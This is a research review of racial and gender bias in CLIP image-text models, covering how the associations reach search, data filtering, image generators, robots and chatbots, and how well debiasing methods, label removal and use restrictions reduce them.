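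Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, used a test that deals with this problem. They studied the ViT-L/14 model trained on 2 billion LAION image-text pairs, which has 384 attention heads, and had it classify 25,416 photographs into 42 occupations. It labelled 78% of female doctors as nurses, compared with 39% of male doctors. The researchers looked for heads whose output pointed towards words for a gender rather than the occupation. They then replaced each suspect head's output with its average over all the pictures, so it no longer varied between pictures.

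Doing this to four heads near the end of the network reduced the overall measure of gender bias from 0.381 to 0.362, and accuracy rose slightly. Replacing randomly chosen heads from the same layers didn't have the same effect, so the four heads seem to carry information about gender that biases the model's judgements. But the reduction is only 5%, so most of the bias must lie elsewhere in the network or survive when those heads stop responding to the picture. The researchers found no such compact group of heads for age. They didn't test race, so we can't tell from their results whether a few heads or many produce the links between Black faces and crime.

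## Do the associations reach systems built on CLIP?

CLIP's associations reach image search directly, because a search engine built on CLIP ranks pictures by the same similarities that researchers measure. Several image generators, robots and chatbots that use CLIP also treat people differently by race and gender, but they contain other trained parts, and the tests don't show how much each part contributes. Nobody appears to have traced a documented harm to CLIP's embeddings.

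### Search uses the similarities directly

Hamidieh and colleagues retrieved the 100 best matches for each word, which is already a simple image search. Anyone searching those photographs with the same model and phrase would have got the same results, including the many Indian women returned for "homemaker".

Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025), in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, measured how well a bias score for an embedding predicts what a search returns. They tested OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14 and the related model BLIP-2, all without extra training. They used 1,000 images for each of six groups (Asian, Black and White men and women), which they made by blending portraits from the Chicago Face Database within each group. They put about 20,000 English words, which people had rated from negative to positive, into sentences such as "This is the word happy."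 Each image then received the score

score = (average similarity to the 25 most positive words − average similarity to the 25 most negative words) / standard deviation of the 50 similarities

The researchers also retrieved the 500 sentences closest to each image and averaged how positive their words were. The two measures had an average correlation of 0.81. Across all 114 analyses, which included searches in the other direction and some without faces, the average correlation was 0.83.

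A high correlation is expected because both measures come from the same similarities. The result still confirms that a 50-word test is a good guide to a much larger search. But each correlation compares images within one group, so it can't show a gap between groups.

Ghate and colleagues compare the groups separately. Black women had the most negative associations (−1.43), followed by Black men (−1.31). White men and women scored 0.44 and 0.45, and Asian women scored 1.21. The researchers rescaled the scores so that the six groups have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the scores show the order of the groups but not how large the original differences were. The scores also combine tests on faces with tests on written names of groups, such as "Black Woman". In the comparison of 131 CLIP models, Black faces were on average closer to pleasant words than White faces were, so the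 order may not hold for other models or for faces alone.

### What happens after further training?

Many systems don't use CLIP's similarities directly. A chatbot that accepts images usually has a connector, a small network that converts the image encoder's output into a form the language model can process. *From Global to Local* (Ramos, Hirota and colleagues, 2025) tested whether CLIP's biases remain after this conversion.

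The researchers chose ten open CLIP models that had similar accuracy but different levels of bias. They joined each one to the same language model, Phi-3, and trained only the connector, on the same data each time. If bias carries over, the more biased CLIP models should produce the more biased systems. They looked for this pattern in 28 comparisons, covering several measures of bias in answering questions about pictures and writing captions. None of the correlations was statistically significant. The strongest was 0.61 (p = 0.06).

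Ramos and colleagues think that training the connector makes the ten systems nearly identical, because each has to fit the same language model. They found that the average similarity between the models' embedding spaces rose from 0.940 before training to 0.994 afterwards. They conclude that bias in the original CLIP model is "largely irrelevant" to bias in the finished system.

This doesn't contradict the study of search. Ghate and colleagues compared images within one model with unaltered embeddings, while Ramos and colleagues compared different models after training had altered the embeddings. CLIP's bias can determine search results and still be a poor predictor of a chatbot's behavior.

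But "largely irrelevant" overstates the result. Comparing ten models can only show the effect of differences between them. If all ten link women with kitchens and the link survives training, all ten systems will have it, and the correlation could still be zero. The models were very similar before training, so they may well share many associations. With only ten models, a correlation also has to be above about 0.63 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

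An overall bias score may also be a poor summary of a model. The CLIP model with the fourth-lowest gender bias on the full set of pictures ranked highest on pictures with guitars. The tests of the finished systems measured accuracy for different groups and stereotyped answers about everyday scenes, but not judgements of character or ability. They therefore can't show whether a link between a face and "criminal" would carry over to those systems.

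### Which photographs does CLIP filter out?

Developers also use CLIP to choose training data for other models. DataComp's creators, like LAION's, kept only image-text pairs whose CLIP similarity was above a threshold. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) repeated this step in *Who's in and who's out?*, using OpenAI's ViT-L/14 to keep the top 30% of 12.8 million pairs from DataComp's pool.

To see who remained, they ran Amazon's face-analysis software on a sample of 100,000 images and found about 11,000 with exactly one face. The sample had 42% more pictures of men than of women before filtering and 64% more afterwards. Among people under 20, however, the filter kept pictures of girls and women more often than pictures of boys and men. It also removed captions with words for LGBTQ+ identities more often than captions with other identity words.

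The results for race follow a different pattern. Hong and colleagues sorted the faces by race by comparing their CLIP embeddings with those of portraits of people who had stated their own race. The filter removed the largest share of pictures in the Asian group, followed by the White, Latino and Black groups. It kept 35% of the pictures of Black men and 29% of those of Black women. Because CLIP did the sorting, these groups may not match how the people in the pictures would describe themselves.

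This is nearly the reverse of what CLIP's scores for faces alone would suggest. Hausladen and colleagues found that Asian women's faces fitted "a photo of a person" best and Black men's worst. But a filter compares each picture with its own caption, and captions may mention race more often when the person is Black, which would improve the match. Hong and colleagues didn't test this, and they note that some groups' pictures may simply come from websites with better captions.

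A filter that uses CLIP will also tend to keep captions that repeat CLIP's associations between groups and words, and remove ones that don't. Hong and colleagues found signs of this for gender. Captions with "technology" or "career" passed more often when they also mentioned men, while captions with "queen" passed more often when they mentioned women. A model trained on the filtered data could then learn a stronger association. The same might happen with race and crime words, but the researchers didn't test this.

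### Portraits from image generators

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion use CLIP's text encoder to process the user's request, but they don't need its image encoder to draw a face. Stereotypes in the generated pictures could come from how CLIP represents the words, from the generator's own training pictures, or both.

Wolfe and colleagues used Stable Diffusion XL-Turbo, which has two CLIP text encoders, to generate 25 portraits of White people and 25 of Black people. They scored the portraits with a separate image model fitted to the human ratings from One Million Impressions, so each score estimates how people would rate the portrait. The table shows some of the differences as effect sizes. Positive figures mean the White portraits scored higher.

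| Attribute | White minus Black |
|---|---|
| Dominant | 1.75 |
| Privileged | 1.54 |
| Dorky | 1.26 |
| Electable | 1.00 |
| Attractive | 0.95 |
| Happy | 0.72 |
| Smart | not significant |
| Trustworthy | not significant |
| Liberal | −0.59 |

If the scores follow a bell curve, a random portrait of a White person scores higher than a random portrait of a Black person about three times in four on electability and about nine times in ten on dominance.

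The result for "smart" doesn't show that the two groups look equally intelligent, because the test could have missed a moderate gap. With so few portraits, the smallest difference to reach significance was 0.59. The result for "trustworthy" is even less informative. When Wolfe and colleagues checked the scoring on portraits they had generated of trustworthy and untrustworthy people, it largely failed to identify the trustworthy ones. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was 0.12, compared with 0.65 for "smart" and 0.98 for "attractive".

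The White portraits also looked older (effect size 1.12), which may explain part of the difference in how dominant or electable the portraits looked. The researchers didn't replace CLIP with another text encoder, so the test can't show how much CLIP contributes.

In *When Algorithms Play Favorites*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2025) studied whether faces generated to look intelligent also look attractive. They generated 13,200 faces with Stable Diffusion 2.1, using prompts such as "Front photo of an intelligent Black woman", with 200 pictures for each combination of trait, race and gender. The traits were attractiveness, intelligence, trustworthiness, sociability and happiness, along with their opposites.

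Faces generated from the positive words tended to resemble the "attractive" faces, and those generated from the negative words tended to resemble the "unattractive" ones. The pattern was strongest for Asian and Black women and inconsistent for White women and men. Every comparison was within a single race and gender, so the results don't show that the generator makes one race look more intelligent than another.

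Doh and colleagues measured the resemblance with CLIP embeddings. They acknowledge that if CLIP links intelligence with attractiveness, it could place the two sets of pictures close together even if people would see little resemblance. Human ratings of the same faces would avoid this problem.

Newer image generators also produce stereotyped portraits. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) prompted two well-known models to alter photographs of faces to show a different race or sexual orientation. The models often made the changes, and the new pictures often exaggerated stereotypes. The researchers also found bias in how image generation portrays criminality.

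### A robot packs "the criminal block"

Hundt, Agnew and colleagues tested a robot that used CLIP to help match commands to objects (*Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes*, 2022). The objects were blocks with photographs of people's faces, and one command was "pack the criminal block in the brown box". None of the photographs showed a criminal, so the robot should have left the blocks alone. In their main example trial, it put a block with a Black man's face in the box first, ranking him as more "criminal" than a White man. They report that the robot's behaviour across all the trials also differed by race.

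The experiment shows how a forced choice can turn an association into an action. But the researchers supplied the word "criminal", and a warehouse robot would rarely receive a command containing it.

Robots can also discriminate without CLIP. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) tested language models that received only written descriptions of people. One of them, Mistral 7B, was most likely to choose harmful actions when the description included words such as "Black", "Palestinian" or "Jewish", and least likely when it included words such as "Japanese" and "European". If a robot combines a language model with CLIP, a biased action could come from either.

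### Early chatbots with image encoders

The same uncertainty affects chatbots. In *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024) tested four early chatbots: LLaVA, mPLUG-Owl, miniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP. Each joins a CLIP-type image encoder to a language model. They used an image generator to make four nearly identical versions of each of 50 scenes, one each with a Black man, a Black woman, a White man and a White woman.

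All four chatbots matched men more often with male-dominated jobs and women with female-dominated ones. When asked whether someone in hospital scrubs was a doctor or a nurse, they tended to choose "doctor" for men and "nurse" for women. Racial differences were weaker in answers to questions about social status, such as whether the person was wealthy or poor. Three chatbots gave White people higher status, but the difference was significant for only two.

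The researchers also tested ten scenes that could look criminal or innocent, such as a person in a ski mask who might be a robber or a skier. When the chatbots had to choose between two descriptions, their answers did not differ significantly by race. But with only ten scenes, the test could have missed a small difference.

Stories and longer descriptions gave a different impression. For a picture of a person in a prison jumpsuit, all four chatbots used words about crime or prison for the Black man, three for the White man, and none for the White woman. In two other scenes, when the person was Black, mPLUG-Owl mentioned a gun that wasn't in the picture. There were exceptions, such as the ski-mask scene, where miniGPT-4 described only the White man as a criminal.

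Fraser and Kiritchenko say that the bias could come from the image encoder, the language model or the training that joins them. The system would give the same answer whether the encoder linked a Black man's face with prison or only detected that he is Black and the language model supplied the stereotype.

### Income, education and safety in newer chatbots

Chen and colleagues used their edited photographs to test newer chatbots. Each of the 48 original pictures shows a person at work and has ten edited versions, one for each combination of five races and two genders. They showed the models two versions of the same photograph and asked who appeared to earn more, who appeared more educated, and whom the user would feel more comfortable approaching. They asked every question twice, swapping the positions of the pictures, and dropped the answer if the model refused or changed its choice.

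The ten groups form 45 possible pairs. The table shows the share of pairs in which a model almost always chose the same group.

| Model | Income | Education | Comfortable to approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 74% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 68% | 7% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision (90B) | 63% | 1% | 21% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 59% | 16% | 28% |

The models often favoured White men and rarely chose Black women when asked about income. They favoured women when asked whom they would approach. A model can therefore favour a group on one question but not on another, as CLIP does with words for warmth and status.

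The preferences look extreme partly because the two pictures are so similar that even a slight preference for one face can decide every comparison. The form of the question can also reverse the result. GPT-5 tended to choose men as more educated when it compared two pictures, but assigned women a higher level of education when it saw one picture at a time.

In another test, closer to a real decision, the models recommended a salary based on a job title, a short biography and a portrait. Changing only the face could change the recommendation. The effect was largest for chief executives, for whom some models recommended much lower salaries if the person wasn't White. For other jobs, the differences were often smaller or reversed.

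OpenAI and Google haven't published the image encoders of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so outsiders can't tell whether a CLIP-type encoder contributes to these results.

### When "cannot tell" is an option

The most recent large test, *FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026), gave chatbots a way to avoid judging. It tested eight models on 1,505 photographs from UTKFace, using 69 questions about hiring, the law and healthcare. The questions included whether the person looked more like a criminal or a law-abiding civilian, and whether the person appeared to be a competent medical professional. For questions like these, *FairLens* counted only "cannot tell" as a sound answer.

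The next table covers a group of questions about roles and traits that a face can't reveal, including both of those examples. It shows how often four of the models gave an answer other than "cannot tell".

| Model | Origin of the image encoder | Answered anyway |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | OpenAI's CLIP | 82.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | SigLIP 2 | 31.9% |
| CogVLM | EVA-CLIP, an open version of CLIP | 30.6% |
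| Ovis2.5 | SigLIP 2 | 5.4% |

Qwen3-VL and Ovis2.5 both started from SigLIP 2, but Qwen3-VL judged people from their faces about six times as often. The encoder therefore can't be the main reason for this difference, although both developers trained it further. How the developers trained the whole system to respond probably matters more. Across all the systems, the rate ranged from 5.4% for Ovis2.5 to 99.0% for Llama 3.2 Vision (11B), and it was 6.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

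A chatbot that answers "cannot tell" may still have an encoder that links certain faces with crime. Its training may only have taught it not to answer that kind of question. That training would not protect an image search tool built on the same encoder.

Differences between races were small on average. Khazaie and colleagues compared how often each group received an unfavourable answer, such as "criminal" or "not competent". The largest gap between races averaged 1.9 percentage points for hiring, 2.1 for legal questions and 3.4 for healthcare. These averages combine many questions, so they don't show how often each race was called "criminal".

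As in the tests on skin tone, gaps and ratios can give different impressions. The researchers' main example is InternVL3, a model that gave unfavourable healthcare answers about Black people 0.9% of the time and about Asian people 0.1% of the time, a ratio of nine to one. The example is weak because the test had only 171 Asian faces and six healthcare questions with an unfavourable option, so 0.1% is about one answer. One more such answer would have halved the ratio, and two more would have cut it to a third of its size. The study reports no significance tests.

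In open-ended answers, the chatbots' bias didn't consistently target Black people. Another language model checked these answers for judgements based on appearance. On hiring questions, it flagged 18.4% of answers about White people and 15.4% of those about Black people. It flagged more answers about men than about women in all three areas. Some questions invited such judgements, for example by asking what mistaken concerns a security officer might have, so the rates are probably higher than in ordinary use.

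FairLens and the test by Chen and colleagues differ greatly in how biased they make chatbots appear. One likely reason is that Chen and colleagues made chatbots choose between two people and dropped refusals, whereas FairLens offered "cannot tell" as an answer and counted it. A company that forced a chatbot to rank job applicants by their photographs would be using it more as Chen and colleagues did.

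### Has anyone traced a real harm to CLIP?

There appears to be no documented case of someone losing a job, coming under suspicion or suffering another specific harm because of CLIP's embeddings. The Google Photos error happened six years before OpenAI released CLIP. The robot, generator and chatbot results all come from experiments.

One documented effect on users came from a precaution. Be My Eyes, an app that helps blind people, used GPT-4 to answer questions about pictures. According to Wolfe and colleagues, the app temporarily stopped describing people because of concern that GPT-4 would make inappropriate judgements about faces. Blind users lost a useful feature, though nobody has shown that CLIP's embeddings caused the concern.

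Hong and colleagues point out that developers have also used CLIP-filtered data to train image generators with tens of millions of users. CLIP has therefore influenced which pictures those generators learned from, but nobody has measured how much this changed the way they portray people of different races.

The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that no harm has occurred. Companies rarely disclose which image encoder they use, and a person who doesn't appear in a search result can't know why. Even with full access, an investigator would have to show that the same system would have acted differently with another encoder. Researchers could test this by changing the encoder in a chatbot, keeping the language model and training the same, and asking questions like those in FairLens. Ramos and colleagues have already swapped encoders in this way, but they tested everyday scenes instead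 of judgements about people.

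## How well can the associations be reduced?

Several methods make CLIP's search results more even across gender and race, some with little loss of accuracy. There is much less evidence on crime labels, animal labels and judgements of character. One method cut crime labels by at least 43% for every racial group that often received them, but made animal labels slightly more common. In one audit, a CLIP model altered to reduce gender bias gave less even results across races than the other three models tested. Leaving out harmful labels is more dependable, but it only works where someone controls the list of labels.

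Most studies of debiasing run an image search and report a measure called MaxSkew. For one query it is

MaxSkew = the largest value, over all groups, of ln(share of the top results / expected share)

and researchers average it over many queries. It is 0 when every group gets its expected share. If men fill 63% of the top 1,000 places and the expected share is 50%, it is ln(63/50), or about 0.23.

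### Training a prompt to confuse a classifier

The method in *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away* leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and places two trainable embeddings before the words of each query. A small neural network, the adversary, predicts a person's gender using only their face's similarity scores for ten words, including "smart", "dumb", "friendly" and "criminal". Training alternates between adjusting the embeddings to make these predictions worse and improving the adversary. If the adversary can do no better than chance, the scores no longer reveal gender.

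Giving every face the same scores would be an easy way to remove the associations, but it would make CLIP useless. To prevent this, the researchers also trained the embeddings to match ordinary photographs with their captions.

Without this second task, MaxSkew for gender in OpenAI's ViT-B/16 fell from 0.233 to 0.073, but the share of Flickr searches with the right picture in the top five fell from 85.9% to 64.2%. With the task, MaxSkew fell to 0.113, ImageNet accuracy dropped by about 1%, and the Flickr share rose to 88.5%. The training captions came from the same Flickr collection, so the rise isn't evidence that debiasing improves search.

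The researchers also repeated OpenAI's test of harmful labels after debiasing for gender.

| Faces | Crime-related | Non-human |
|---|---|---|
| White | 26.9% → 14.9% | 0.2% → 0.8% |
| Middle Eastern | 8.8% → 4.5% | 0.1% → 0.5% |
| Latino | 4.8% → 1.7% | 0.0% → 0.1% |
| Black | 3.0% → 1.7% | 0.2% → 0.8% |
| Indian | 2.7% → 0.1% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| Southeast Asian | 0.5% → 0.4% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| East Asian | 0.5% → 0.3% | 0.1% → 0.1% |

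The ten training words included "criminal" but no animal names, which may be why only the crime labels became rarer. But the list also contained race labels, so some of the improvement could come from a better match with phrases such as "white man".

*Evaluating the Fairness of Discriminative Foundation Models in Computer Vision* tested the model these researchers released and found that it reduced bias less than other methods did. The paper suggests that the training put too much weight on preserving accuracy.

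### Removing a direction

A simpler method uses the geometry of the embeddings. The difference between the embeddings of "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor" gives a direction that carries gender. If a is that direction, scaled to length 1, one can remove it from an embedding e by calculating

u = e − (e · a) a

and stretching the result back to length 1. The term e · a is how far e points along the gender direction.

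An invented example with only two dimensions shows the effect. The first number is the gender direction and the second is everything else.

| Item | Embedding | Similarity to "doctor" before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a doctor" | (0.28, 0.96) | – | – |
| Photograph of a man | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Photograph of a woman | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Removing the gender direction from the text turns (0.28, 0.96) into (0, 0.96), which is then rescaled to (0, 1). The two photographs now fit "doctor" equally well. But the text "a photo of a male doctor", say (0.8, 0.6), also becomes (0, 1), so a user who asks for male doctors will get women just as often as men. The method works the same way for race but needs more directions, up to six for seven groups.

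*Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (2023) introduced a version for CLIP that needs no extra training or data and adds a calibration step to bring pairs such as "male doctor" and "female doctor" closer together. In *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees*, Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026) remove only part of the direction, using a formula that balances the remaining bias against the change in meaning. For the text in the example, this would shrink the gender part from 0.28 to about 0.11 and the gap between the man and the woman from 0.34 to 0.13. Their method also changes image embeddings.

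They compared several methods on OpenAI's ViT-L/14, using everyday photographs from COCO and groups defined by both gender and skin tone.

| Method | MaxSkew | Right picture in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.134 | 83.8% |
| Calibrated projection (2023) | 0.138 | 75.2% |
| Deleting the numbers most related to gender or race | 0.099 | 76.1% |
| Lian and colleagues | 0.101 | 81.1% |

The newest method gives nearly the best balance with the smallest trade-off, but the gain is small. A MaxSkew of 0.134 means the most favoured group appears about 14% more often than its share, and 0.101 means about 11%. The test includes skin tone, which is rare, but it measures who appears in search results rather than who gets a harmful label.

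*Evaluating the Fairness of Discriminative Foundation Models in Computer Vision* tested a related method, fair PCA, on 16 pairs of labels, including "gorilla" and "person". Fair PCA uses face photographs with race labels to learn what to remove. It reduced the racial gaps more than deleting numbers did, and ImageNet accuracy with ViT-B/16 fell only from 63.8% to 63.5%. But the gap reduction is an average over all the pairs, so it doesn't show what happened to "gorilla".

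The same paper describes an earlier experiment by Nassim Dehouche on judgements of character and status. CLIP sorted 10,000 computer-generated portraits using pairs of words such as "rich" and "poor". Removing the gender direction weakened the links between men and "rich" and between women and "attractive". The paper reports no such improvement for race or for "intelligent".

Critics of the same technique in language models argued that it hides bias without removing it, because words that had leaned towards one gender still lay close together afterwards. Similarly, in CLIP, hair or clothing may still reveal gender after the main gender direction is removed. Fair PCA made different groups' average similarities statistically indistinguishable for most queries, but the top search results could still favour one group.

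### Switching off features

Interpretability research offers a more selective way to edit an embedding. In *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, An, Jang and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, which they trained on faces without using labels. This network rewrites an embedding as a much longer list of features, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the embedding from that list. They looked for features that were active for at least 90% of one group's photographs but not for other groups', and set the strongest ones to zero. The final embedding mixes the rebuilt version with the original.

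The researchers compared the chosen features with randomly chosen ones to check that the chosen features mattered. The table shows MaxSkew for race on FairFace with ViT-B/16. It also shows accuracy on an easy test with ten kinds of object, on which the original model scored 99.5%.

| Share of rebuilt embedding | Random features off | Race features off | Object accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.610 | 0.558 | 97.5% |
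| 100% | 0.576 | 0.435 | 59.1% |

(The accuracy figures appear to come from runs with the gender features off.)

At the full setting, the race features make a clear difference, but the model can no longer recognise many ordinary objects. At the 60% setting, which An and colleagues recommend, the most favoured of seven races would take about 25% of the top places instead of 26%, compared with an equal share of 14%.

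Turning off the features that supposedly carry gender reduced gender skew barely more than turning off random features. MaxSkew fell from 0.188 in the original model to 0.139 with the gender features off at the 60% setting, and to 0.141 with random features off. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from rebuilding the embedding, which loses information of every kind.

### Changing the data

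If CLIP learns its associations from captions, changing the captions should change the associations. *CLIP the Bias* (2024) tested a simple case by measuring how much more probable CLIP models rated "man" than "woman" across 8,000 ImageNet pictures, most of which should give no reason to prefer either word. Training on more data hardly reduced this gap, but balancing the data did. The data used last in training had a large effect even when it made up only 10% of the total, so a developer could correct an existing model by fine-tuning it on balanced data.

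That result is about which gender CLIP assumes by default. A dataset with equal numbers of men and women can still pair "nurse" or "criminal" more often with one gender, and correcting the crime associations would mean balancing the crime-related captions by race as well. Filtering the data for quality is no substitute for this balancing, since the comparison of 131 CLIP models linked such filtering with stronger associations.

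A more targeted option is to fine-tune CLIP on pictures that differ only in race or gender. Training would penalise any difference between the scores that the Black and White versions of a face get for "a competent person". Since nothing else in the picture is supposed to change, this shouldn't make CLIP unlearn anything useful. But if the image generator makes one group look slightly odd, CLIP could learn to ignore the oddness instead of race. Liang and colleagues, Lui and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues made such pictures to test models, not to retrain them, so their results don't show how well this would work.

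FairCLIP, a related method that Luo and colleagues proposed in 2024, fine-tunes CLIP on ordinary image-text pairs and penalises differences between each group's similarity scores and the scores overall. Its developers reported that it made the diagnosis of glaucoma from eye scans both fairer and more accurate. Bakker, Bernardy and colleagues (2025), in *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"*, repeated the work and also tried the method on FairFace. The penalty shrank the differences between the scores but made glaucoma diagnosis neither fairer nor more accurate, so reducing a gap in similarity scores evidently doesn't guarantee fairer decisions. They also found that the original code calculated the similarities differently from the published description and used the test data to choose the final model.

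### Can reducing gender bias increase racial bias?

Hamidieh and colleagues included DebiasCLIP, a model altered with the adversarial prompt method, in their audit of four CLIP models. Of the four, DebiasCLIP had the most even search results by gender and the least even by race. Compared with OpenAI's model, it linked "ambitious" and "rich" more strongly with White people and less strongly with Southeast Asian people. It also linked "terrorist" more strongly with Middle Eastern men and less strongly with Middle Eastern women, which widened the gender gap for that group.

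They conclude that reducing one bias can significantly increase another. The comparison doesn't quite show this, because DebiasCLIP is based on ViT-B/16 and they compared it with OpenAI's ViT-B/32. The two base models can differ greatly before any debiasing, as they did for "dermatologist" in Siddiqui and colleagues' test.

*A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away* compared the same ViT-B/16 model before and after debiasing for gender, and found the opposite. MaxSkew for race fell by 40%, from 0.549 to about 0.33. But the gender result reported beside it matches the version that lost a quarter of its search performance, so the scores may have become more even partly because they carried less information. The audit also covered religion, politics and many other subjects missing from the ten training words.

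The two results leave it uncertain whether debiasing for gender usually makes racial bias worse, but there are good reasons why it can. The adversary predicts only gender, so training does not penalise large racial gaps. The two added embeddings also shift the meaning of every query, and moving it away from features linked with gender may move it towards features linked with race. Hamidieh and colleagues compare the way reducing one bias can increase another to the game Whac-A-Mole.

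Averages can also hide changes in smaller groups. Suppose half the men in a collection are Middle Eastern. If their similarity to "terrorist" rises by 0.01 and the other men's falls by 0.03, the average for men falls by 0.01 and moves closer to the women's. A test for gender alone would show an improvement. Lian and colleagues call the general problem "fairness gerrymandering", and they avoid part of it by removing the directions for combined groups, such as women with darker skin.

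Other methods can have side effects too. When An and colleagues switched off age features at full strength, MaxSkew for race was 0.630, compared with 0.576 when they switched off random features. But at the 60% setting, switching off age features slightly reduced it.

Anyone who debiases a model therefore needs to test it again for every combination of groups that matters. Researchers have rarely done this for the judgements discussed here. The audit of DebiasCLIP covers some words by race and gender together, and two studies cover crime or animal labels by race. None of these studies measures animal or crime labels by skin tone after debiasing, so it is unknown whether any of the methods would reduce the gap that Hazirbas and colleagues found.

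### Changing the labels

A company that uses CLIP with a fixed list of labels can leave out "gorilla" and "criminal", as Google did with primate labels in its Photos app. CLIP can't assign a label that isn't on the list, and removing these labels doesn't reduce its general accuracy.

The objection to removing harmful labels is that the association remains in the model. A face that would have been labelled "criminal" gets the highest-scoring label left on the list, which could be "suspicious person". Removing labels also fails wherever users can type their own, as anyone who downloads CLIP can. The objection matters much less in a closed product with a short list of harmless labels, because the association has no obvious way to affect anyone.

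Adding labels that plainly describe people can also help. In OpenAI's test, adding the label "child" removed most of the harmful labels for young children. The new label gives the model a better option for a face without preventing legitimate uses of the other labels. But it helps only with people it fits. It also leaves the ratios between the old labels' probabilities unchanged, and it makes no difference to a search for "criminal".

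A third option is to let the system decline to answer. For questions about honesty or criminality, declining is the right response to any face, and some recent chatbots do so nearly every time. CLIP has no built-in way to decline. Adding the label "none of these" is unreliable because CLIP tends to ignore negation. A developer could reject every match below a minimum similarity, but Black faces have lower similarity even to "a photo of a person", so the system would probably reject more of them. Requiring a clear margin between the best two labels would avoid that problem, but CLIP can be confidently wrong, so a strong association could still pass.

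Search engines can also run separate searches for "a female doctor" and "a male doctor" and show equal numbers from each. In *Evaluating the Fairness of Discriminative Foundation Models in Computer Vision*, this method beat all the debiased models on gender. Judging by the average skew on FairFace, the less favoured gender would typically have about 10 of the top 100 places with the original CLIP and about 48 with split searches. For race, fair PCA did slightly better than split searches in the top 100 results. Splitting a search for "criminal" by race would balance the results but still wrongly present people as criminals.

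### Barring uses

Some uses may be wrong even if the model treats all groups equally. *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away* argues that rating faces for criminality is extremely hard to justify and may have no appropriate use. Equal scores wouldn't solve the problem, because a face doesn't show whether someone is a criminal. Companies sometimes accept this kind of argument. In 2022 Microsoft withdrew a service that inferred people's emotions, partly because scientists don't agree on what "emotions" are.

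Besides putting every deployed use out of scope, the model card that OpenAI published for CLIP sets some narrower limits:

- Image search, even in a restricted setting, is not recommended without thorough testing on a specific, fixed list of labels.
- Surveillance and facial recognition are always out of scope, however well the model performs.
- Uses should be limited to English.

The card doesn't single out judgements of character, but deploying a system that makes them would break the rule against deployment. According to the card, OpenAI tested CLIP on race, gender and harmful labels to find risks, not to endorse such tasks.

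Barring certain uses of CLIP doesn't require finding and removing every association, but it is hard to enforce. A model card can't stop anyone from running a downloaded model, and the millions of monthly downloads suggest that many people use CLIP for more than the research it was meant for. A ban on judging faces also wouldn't cover less visible uses, such as filtering training data.
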